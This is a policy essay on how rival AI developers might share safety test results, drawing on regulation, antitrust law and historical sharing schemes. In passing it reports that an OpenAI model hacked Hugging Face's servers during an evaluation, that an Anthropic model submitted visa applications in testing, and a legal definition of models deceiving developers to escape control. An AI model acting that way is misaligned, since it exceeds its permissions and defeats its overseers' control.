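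Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice, which commits them to send the AI Office a report on each new model, including how they assessed its risks. Most of the large American developers signed the code. Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both.

The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It also allows the Commission to share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them. The Commission does not need the developer's consent to do this, whereas the BRUSA partners' third-party rule required each side to get the other's consent before passing its material to anyone else.

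California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger the public, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These confidential summaries matter more for secret results, because a company may use a powerful model for months before anyone outside hears of it.

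Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A bad test result does not normally count as one. One of the law's definitions covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but it excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. So if a model shows an alarming skill in a developer's tests, California may learn of it only through the summaries.

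From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents that combines the details and makes them anonymous. Competitors can then learn what kinds of things went wrong but should not be able to tell at which company. The state may give the original reports to the federal government.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office. A report written that quickly will often have to leave out the cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May brief that deadlines set as if the investigation were already finished lead to unreliable reports or unreasonable burdens.

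The Forum also warns against letting membership of a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. Its members have an obvious interest in saying so, since they would have to report, but the fear is reasonable. Nobody at Bletchley Park risked a fine when Taylor cabled Washington about what he had read in Hut 3. But a company that tells its rivals about a dangerous failure must now consider that a regulator might hear of it and decide that the company should have reported it weeks earlier.

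### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities, including in cybersecurity and biology, and an internal team should check that those controls work. An independent outside auditor should make its own assessment. The internal team and the auditor both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

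The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies set no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company then agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

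The auditors will be new readers of secret results, since they will probably need to see some unpublished results to judge whether a company's controls catch dangerous capabilities. If one firm audits two developers, it will know things about each that the other would like to know. BRUSA-style rules would probably need to cover who at that firm has access. The accord does not provide for the companies to exchange results with each other, but they did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards. At those meetings they could compare methods without revealing what a particular model can do.

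The government is setting up another channel for reports from AI companies. In October the federal task force on AI, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). An Anthropic model had earlier submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system that warns the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

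The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Michael's system could collect in one place the jailbreaks that the Forum's members now exchange among themselves, along with those from companies outside the Forum. Its announced purpose is to warn the government, and a developer whose model had the same weakness would benefit only if a government official had the authority and the will to pass the warning on.

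## What changes when the parties are commercial rivals?

In 1943 the British and Americans were exchanging other people's secrets, and the decrypts usually embarrassed the Germans, if anyone. An AI developer that shares an evaluation result is normally reporting on its own product, so the result may embarrass the developer.

BRUSA offers little precedent for sharing the results of failed safety tests. The closest equivalent would have been a report of a weakness in one's own cipher machine, and the 1943 agreement did not cover those machines. An AI scheme would therefore start by sharing the kind of secret that each wartime partner kept to itself.

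### The cost of a bad result

The Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will bring regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. A federal bill of June 2026 gives them some reason to worry about penalties. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, auditors licensed by CAISI would inspect frontier developers. A developer would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found, and each violation would cost it $1 million. A developer that had already described the hazard to its competitors would have created a record of when it knew about it.

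That record could also turn up in court. In an American civil suit, each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other, even those marked confidential. If a model helped somebody poison a water supply, the victims' lawyers would look for evidence of what the developer had known, and they might find a warning it had sent its rivals six months earlier. Rivals that had read the warning could no longer claim ignorance if their own models failed in the same way.

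A shared finding may help or hurt a developer in court, depending on what the developer did next. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published safety reports. Warning rivals would be good evidence of care if the company also fixed its own model, but evidence of recklessness if it kept selling the model unchanged. Its lawyers will therefore want to delay the warning until a fix is ready, which may be weeks after the rivals needed it.

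Lost sales are harder to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering findings about each other's models in August 2025, and both companies kept growing. But customers were already using those models and could judge them directly. A flaw found in only one company's model would help a rival's sales staff more, especially if they learned of it a week before a hospital chain chose its supplier.

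Governments complicate this because they both regulate models and buy them. An official who reads a result for oversight will still remember it if they later sit on a purchasing committee.

### Capability, timing and staff

Results also reveal a company's plans. If a developer tells its competitors that its unreleased model has broken into a well-defended network, they learn roughly how strong its next product will be and can guess that a release is near. They might rush out their own model with less testing, in which case the warning would have made things worse.

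This matters much less once the model is on sale and its scores are in a system card. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of competition regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Ordinary commercial caution would explain it just as well. Yet warnings about unreleased models are often the most useful, because they give other developers time to prepare their own tests and safeguards.

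The wartime partners also had more control over where their people went. BRUSA restricted transfers of codebreakers, but an AI researcher can resign. California, where several of the largest developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies to someone who leaves, but it is hard to prove what she remembered and used.

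Researchers already move between developers and take their know-how with them, so this problem is easy to exaggerate. A sharing scheme would add the risk that one person carries several companies' secrets at once. Suppose someone at OpenAI had read confidential findings from Anthropic and Google, then left for xAI, which does not belong to the Forum. xAI would gain an employee who knew weak points of three competitors, without having shared anything in return.

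### A simple model of repeated sharing

Companies might accept all these drawbacks if they gained enough from one another's results and expected to be caught if they withheld their own. A small illustrative model shows how these two conditions interact.

Several companies share results once every period, say every three months. Each gains B from the others' results and loses c by disclosing its own. A company values a benefit in the next period at δ (delta) times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A company that withholds its results avoids losing c, but in each period there is a chance d that the others detect it and sharing ends for good.

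A company that always shares gets B − c in each period. Each period counts for δ times as much as the one before, so the total is (B − c)/(1 − δ). A company that always withholds gets the whole of B, but the arrangement survives into the next period only with probability 1 − d. Each period therefore counts for δ(1 − d) times the one before, and the total is B/(1 − δ + δd). Sharing is stable when the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

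c/B ≤ δd/(1 − δ + δd)

The left side is the loss from disclosing as a fraction of the benefit received, and the right side is the largest value of that fraction at which a party still does better by being honest.

| Chance per period of detecting withholding (d) | Highest stable c/B when δ = 0.9 | Highest stable c/B when δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

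Suppose that B is 100, c is 30 and δ is 0.9. Honest sharing is then worth 700 in total. If the other companies detect withholding one time in ten, withholding is worth about 526, so companies share. If they detect it one time in fifty, withholding is worth about 847. Each company then does better by withholding, and the arrangement collapses even though all of them would gain by keeping it. If δ is 0.5, the arrangement collapses even when they detect withholding one time in ten. A company might care that little about the future if it expected the next few months to decide who wins the market.

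Real companies can also withhold selectively. A developer can share twenty jailbreaks and keep back the one result that would seriously hurt it. In the example, a company that is caught loses 700 from the next period on. With a one-in-ten chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss from a single omission is 0.1 × 0.9 × 700, or 63, so the company will withhold any result if disclosing it would lose the company more than 63. Companies could therefore share many results for years while withholding the ones that matter most.

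Withholding would be hard to detect, because a company in the Forum sees only what its rivals choose to send. It would be much more likely to be detected if someone else held the same results. When CAISI or UK AISI has tested a model, its staff can notice that the developer has left out a finding, but rivals benefit only if the testers are free to tell them.

The model is too optimistic because it treats the companies as equals. The developer with the strongest AI system learns least from the others and reveals most, so its B is low and its c is high. The model also assumes the other members will carry out the threat to end sharing, although that would hurt the honest members too.

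### When competition law forbids an exchange

Companies that do want to share have to consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as automatically illegal, or illegal per se. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

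Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, unless it is part of an agreement that is illegal per se. An exchange is most likely to be unlawful when it helps a few large sellers predict one another's prices, output or plans. Sharing a jailbreak between security teams does not help them do that. Sharing a result that reveals a release date is riskier, and agreeing to delay the release is riskier still. Felstead explains that a court could easily treat such an agreement as a restriction of output.

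A safety motive may not do much to protect rivals from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, shoddy work. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection of expert opinions, quotes a competition expert who thinks this case arguably stops authorities from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

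Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can break this rule by exchanging sensitive information, even at a single meeting and even if only one of them discloses anything, because the law presumes that a recipient that stays in the market will use the information. Article 101(3) permits an agreement that brings benefits and gives consumers a fair share of them, if its restrictions are indispensable and it does not eliminate competition. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

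Legitimate technical talks between rivals can lead to collusion, as a European Commission decision of 2021 shows. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had been meeting to discuss systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, and much of that cooperation was lawful. But they also reached an understanding that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers that regularly compared safeguards could gradually reach a similar understanding, in which each knew that nobody else planned to exceed the minimum.

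### The 2015 cybersecurity law

American companies once had the same worry about sharing news of cyberattacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, found that lawyers were advising companies not to share. They announced that competition law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the announcement left too much uncertainty, partly because a statement by federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

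Under the act, private companies do not violate competition law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange defensive measures or signs of cyber threats, or help each other deal with a threat. The act also limits their liability for sharing that meets its conditions. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act contains protections on disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of shared information.

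An AI company could probably rely on the act to share an unfixed software flaw that its model found. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act also covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. The act seems very unlikely to cover a finding that a model helps people grow a pathogen, because that finding has nothing to do with computer security.

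The act's original ten-year term ran out on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through a series of short extensions that keep it in force in early December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that the current extension lasts until 11 December and that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech. A company setting up a long-term exchange would be unwise to depend on this law alone.

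### Proposals for an AI exemption

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill modelled partly on the 2015 act. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about listed AI risks, which include models helping with biological, chemical and cyber weapons and humans losing control of a model. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model's development or release, if the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

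The bill has several safeguards against abuse. A company sued by a competitor or customer would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. The bill does not permit exchanges of price or cost information. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop even a well-meant arrangement by showing that it was likely to increase the risks overall.

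The bill would let competitors receive information but limit what they do with it, like the Forum's agreement and unlike the 1946 BRUSA ban on commercial use. It also leaves out the 2015 act's restriction on companies exchanging information about future competitive plans. Leaving this out would help developers share results from unreleased models, but it would also make abuse easier.

The bill would protect companies only against claims under competition law. A regulator could still penalise them for what they revealed, and victims could still use those disclosures in court. The bill would exempt the notices of planned delays from public disclosure, but not the findings that companies send each other.

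*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By September the idea had become much more controversial. On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

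Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four developers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat this public exchange as an unlawful agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Public agreement with an essay looks like thin evidence of a conspiracy, but the suit shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act, and Justice Department guidance would not stop them.

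Officials were sceptical too. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development. In October, according to another Law360 headline, the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

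These attacks mostly target agreements to slow down. They have much less force against an exchange of jailbreaks or test results, and Congress could protect that exchange without permitting coordinated delays. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety work.

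It is unclear how much competition law is holding companies back. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security calls fear of competition law a central deterrent, though its contributors had advised the bill's sponsors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, said companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Miller, a practising lawyer, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

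Competition law may well stop engineers from phoning their counterparts when they find a problem, but it does not fully explain why the Forum's members seem to make so little use of their existing permission to share capability results.

### Would rivals be candid?

The strongest reason for doubt is that a company controls what it finds as well as what it shares. If disclosing a dangerous capability would hurt the company, its easiest response is to avoid discovering it. A developer can run fewer tests, stop before trying the best harness, or describe an alarming result vaguely. Nobody could catch it withholding a finding it never made. Even without such evasions, AI companies have less in common than the US Army and Navy, which still kept Ultra from each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to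 the public when Amodei called for restraint. Investors in such a company would not want it to be candid about its worst results.

Rival companies have a reason to share findings because an accident at one could harm them all. Suppose a disaster involving any company's model would cost each of them an amount L, because the public would turn against AI or the government would shut down their products. If disclosing a finding lowers the chance of that disaster by p, the disclosing company's expected loss falls by pL, whatever the others do. If disclosure costs c = 30 and L = 10,000, a reduction of more than 0.3 percentage points would make sharing worthwhile, even if the company received nothing in return and nobody could detect withholding.

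This could well apply to a jailbreak that worked on every major model, or to a flaw in how companies confine models during tests. During one evaluation, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every developer running similar tests had reason to want the details, and OpenAI had reason to share them, because a second escape from another company's test would have strengthened the case for restricting all developers.

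The argument is weaker when the damage would fall mainly on one company. A developer might gain customers from a rival's disgrace, and warning the rival would give up that chance. The argument is also weak for capability results that rivals cannot use to make their own models safer. The companies would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they would still share less than the public would want.

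The threat of regulation can encourage companies to share, because they want to show that they can manage the risks themselves. Once the rules exist, the fear of alerting a regulator discourages sharing, though less so for results that a company has to report anyway.

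## How have other sharing schemes coped with commercial rivalry?

Competitors in several industries already share information that could embarrass them or help a rival. The table compares five arrangements. The first is Anglo-American cooperation on the atomic bomb, which the two governments were negotiating at the same time as BRUSA.

| Scheme | Who held the information? | What limited commercial use? | What made members candid? | Outcome |
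|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic cooperation, 1941–46 | Each government, increasingly the American one | Britain gave up its claim to industrial benefits | Little except mutual need | Mostly ended after the war |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since 1979 | An institute funded by plant operators | Operators seldom competed for customers | Inspections, insurance and pressure from peers | Still running |
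| Aviation safety pools, since 1976 | NASA and a non-profit contractor | Airlines see industry totals, not each other's records | Leniency, and automatic flight recordings | Still running |
| Cyber threat centres, since 1999 | Member-run centres or government | Mostly trust | Very little, except for defence contractors | Still running, with few active contributors |
| Merger "clean teams" | Outside advisers or walled-off staff | Team members stay out of sales and pricing | The buyer can walk away or sue | Routine, and temporary by design |

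### The atomic bomb

Atomic research promised power stations as well as bombs, so Britain and the United States had a future industry to compete over. In the autumn of 1941 Britain was ahead, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British thought they had the better science and showed no enthusiasm for the idea. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset".

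In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who chaired the committee overseeing the American atomic bomb project, gave his government three choices: stop exchanging information with Britain, exchange everything, or share only what the recipient could use during the war. He recommended the third in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), and Roosevelt agreed. Engineers in both countries working on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, could talk freely. Scientists could exchange research on plutonium but not plant designs. The British would get nothing from the secret laboratory designing the bomb.

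The United States applied the need-to-know rule to an ally. Britain had no plans to build production plants during the war, so under this rule it did not need the designs, although it would want them badly afterwards. Bush calculated that even a complete break would slow the American work only slightly. One of his main worries was that Canada might retaliate by withholding uranium ore and heavy water, a material for reactors.

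Bush justified the restriction on grounds of wartime need and secrecy. He and his colleague James Conant also suspected Britain of commercial motives, though Bush's report does not make that accusation. *Conant on the role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) describes their worry that Britain wanted scientific and commercial prestige after the war. The director of the British project came from Imperial Chemical Industries, a large manufacturer, which added to their suspicion.

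The British had similar suspicions, with some reason. Kimball (2007) recounts in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* that Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told the British ambassador about American officials who expected to return to big business and wanted to keep control of the commercial uses. In a telegram of 16 February 1943, which the State Department later published, Churchill complained that the Americans wanted reports of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs".

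Churchill was in Washington that May when Travis and Strong signed BRUSA there. On 25 May his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, met Bush and explained that Britain wanted atomic weapons after the war, not business opportunities. A telegram in the Churchill Papers (1943) records that Roosevelt then agreed to resume the exchange, on the understanding that the bomb would be available for use in the current war. But Roosevelt failed to tell Bush, so nothing changed for weeks.

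Churchill finally dealt with the commercial suspicion by letting the American president set the terms on which Britain could enjoy "any post-war advantages of an industrial or commercial character". This concession was part of the *Quebec Agreement*, which he and Roosevelt signed on 19 August 1943. The agreement also barred each country from telling third parties about the work without the other's consent.

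The agreement set different sharing rules for different people and kinds of information. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* quotes the terms. Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers could discuss everything. Scientists could exchange research with people in the same part of the field. Sharing information about large plants required a special arrangement approved by the committee. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used the vaguer passages to restrict British visitors to narrow areas of work, but British scientists still gained access to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

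The Quebec clause bound only the weaker partner and relied on the goodwill of the stronger one, unlike the BRUSA partners' commercial ban of 1946. A small AI developer that accepted such terms from the market leader would let a competitor decide which products it could sell.

The goodwill did not last. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought this entitled Britain to American help with its reactors. Truman replied that he had understood it to cover only basic science. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily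 on raw materials, where they gained, but much less on information, where Britain would gain.

Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which prohibited exchanges with other nations about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also controlled "restricted data", which covered power production as well as weapons, and allowed the death penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had helped make the bill stricter. Secrecy had protected the Quebec Agreement from enemies, but it also meant that nobody in Congress could defend the agreement. Congress did not learn about it until 1947, after unknowingly overriding a promise the country had made.

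Britain was still receiving half the new uranium ore while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and the two countries resumed sharing information in nine areas. Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less in these areas than Britain wanted. Durable cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had built its own bombs and the Soviet Sputnik satellite had alarmed Washington.

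The same two governments had signed a lasting codebreaking agreement in March 1946, five months before the Atomic Energy Act. That agreement probably survived because both countries kept producing something the other wanted, and because no one expected to build an industry on codebreaking. Frontier AI is closer to the atomic case. A developer that pulls far ahead may decide, as Bush did, that it can manage without its partners.

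### Nuclear power stations

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening but recovered in time. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who faced much the same problem in March 1979 and let part of the reactor core melt. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, partly to make sure that plants received such warnings.

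INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, watches the work, interviews people and writes a confidential report. INPO then grades the plant, and the chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, notes that the companies oversee INPO but also gave it ample authority to press individual members to change.

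Insurance makes INPO membership hard to refuse. After a serious accident, federal law can require the owner of every large American reactor to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor to compensate the victims. The companies also own a mutual insurer, which expects its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear regulation, thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. AI companies have no comparable obligation to pay for a rival's disaster.

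INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who describes the episode in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's power depended on the regulator's backing.

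INPO has kept most of its material from the public. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily and in confidence. The regulator does not see everything either. The NRC (2019) told a person seeking old records that, under its agreement with INPO, it has no access to the operating-experience reports on INPO's network. This secrecy probably makes engineers more willing to write down their mistakes, but outsiders cannot easily check whether INPO is too lenient with its members.

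The industry did improve. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and companies learned to refuel faster and closed some poorly performing reactors. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, a problem that both INPO and the NRC had missed for years.

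It is also unclear how well INPO's methods work among competitors. In 1979 most of its members were local monopolies. Many states later opened their electricity markets and some companies sold their reactors, which gives a partial test. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not generally get worse at the plants that were sold, and by some measures it improved. That is encouraging, but learning about equipment faults at another power station does little to help a company win customers.

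Oil companies had more to lose from sharing than nuclear operators did. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO. The commission recognised that oil companies might be reluctant to reveal proprietary methods to one another, and wanted the institute to be independent of the industry's main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The companies instead set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside that group.

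### Airlines

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a confidential reporting programme. But pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the reports went to NASA, which had the technical knowledge but no power to punish anyone. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they publish a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

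Airlines pool much more data in Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a system the FAA launched in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, analyses aircraft recordings and crew reports. An airline can compare its own rate of, say, unstable landings with the industry average, but it cannot look up a competitor's rate. The system also relies less on pilots' candour, because the recordings capture a bad landing whether or not the pilot reports it.

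Airlines compete only mildly on safety. They rarely advertise better safety records than their competitors, since few passengers want to think about crashes when they buy a ticket. AI developers, by contrast, sometimes promote their models as safer than the alternatives.

The safety record is excellent, but it is hard to say how much the 2007 system contributed. A joint government and industry team credits its work with helping to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the system did not exist for most of that period. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors still had only limited access to the system's information.

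Collecting data does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

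The airlines' pool also depends on aircraft already in service, whereas an AI evaluation often concerns a product still in development. Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer comparison. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about that system while the agency was deciding what training pilots would need. Airlines could not have pooled that information, because Boeing had kept it to itself.

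### Banks and defence contractors

Banks compete for customers, but criminals often use the same trick on several of them in turn. American financial companies therefore founded a centre in 1999 to exchange warnings about attacks. A member can warn the others without giving them its name, so it can report a break-in without alarming its customers.

Such centres commonly mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government agency devised in the early 2000s. RED limits a message to the people who receive it directly. AMBER lets them pass it to colleagues, and to clients who need it to protect themselves. GREEN allows circulation within the wider security community, and CLEAR allows publication. The sender chooses the colour, and anyone who wants to share the message more widely must ask the sender. This is a form of originator control that is easy to apply. But the colours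 only restrict who may read a message, not whether a reader may use it to improve a product, and the protocol has no legal force of its own.

Contributions are very uneven. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 led the Department of Homeland Security to expand an automatic exchange of threat indicators, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators to the department, although many more were receiving them. The law's protections gave companies little reason to contribute.

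An exchange that relies on a few contributors can also shrink suddenly. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because security concerns had led one large federal contributor to stop sending them.

The Pentagon has more influence over its contractors because it is also their customer. Its cybercrime centre collects reports from defence companies and removes the victim's name before sharing the technical details with the others. Since 2013, contracts have also required companies to report certain breaches within 72 hours. A government that buys AI models could put a similar condition in its contracts, though it would have no such influence over a developer that did not want its business.

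Secret information may add little to what companies already know. In 2011 the Pentagon tried giving contractors' internet providers signs of attack that the NSA had collected. The *Washington Post* later reported that, according to a Carnegie Mellon University evaluation, only two of 52 detections of malicious activity came from NSA information that the companies did not already have. This was an early trial, but it is a reason to check whether shared information helps before building an elaborate compartment for it.

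### Clean teams

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one maker of hospital beds wants to buy another. To decide on a price, it needs to know what the other company charges each hospital. If the deal fails, it can use those prices to undercut a competitor. Competition law also requires the two companies to behave as rivals until the merger is complete.

Rival companies planning a merger can share sensitive data through a clean team, a small group that may see the data but has no part in pricing or sales. It often consists of outside consultants, sometimes with a few employees from other departments. The team works in a separate data room and writes a summary, for example that the merged company could save $20 million a year on steel. Lawyers check that the summary does not reveal individual prices before the buyer's managers read it. Some agreements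 keep employees on the team out of sales jobs for months if the merger falls through.

Courts and regulators take these precautions seriously. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that two health insurers had conspired before their merger, noting that they had mostly exchanged general or averaged information and had used lawyers to filter the more sensitive details. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecommunications company Altice €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal, partly because Altice had received detailed commercial information about PT Portugal without any confidentiality agreement.

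Nobody seems to have measured how often clean teams leak, and a leak that only helps a salesman guess a price might never be discovered. Clean teams also have an easier job than AI evaluators would. A merger team answers a few questions for a deal that will close or collapse within months, and the seller has a strong reason to cooperate because it wants the sale. An AI team would have to read rivals' results year after year. The people best able to understand a new jailbreak may also be the engineers a developer least wants to keep away from its products.

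### What the lasting schemes have in common

INPO, NASA's reporting system and the banks' centre have all lasted more than 25 years. In each, a separate organisation receives the sensitive reports, so members do not have to hand everything directly to a competitor. Each keeps to a narrow subject and gives members warnings they can use in their own work. The atomic partners had a joint committee, but each government held its own secrets and could stop sending them.

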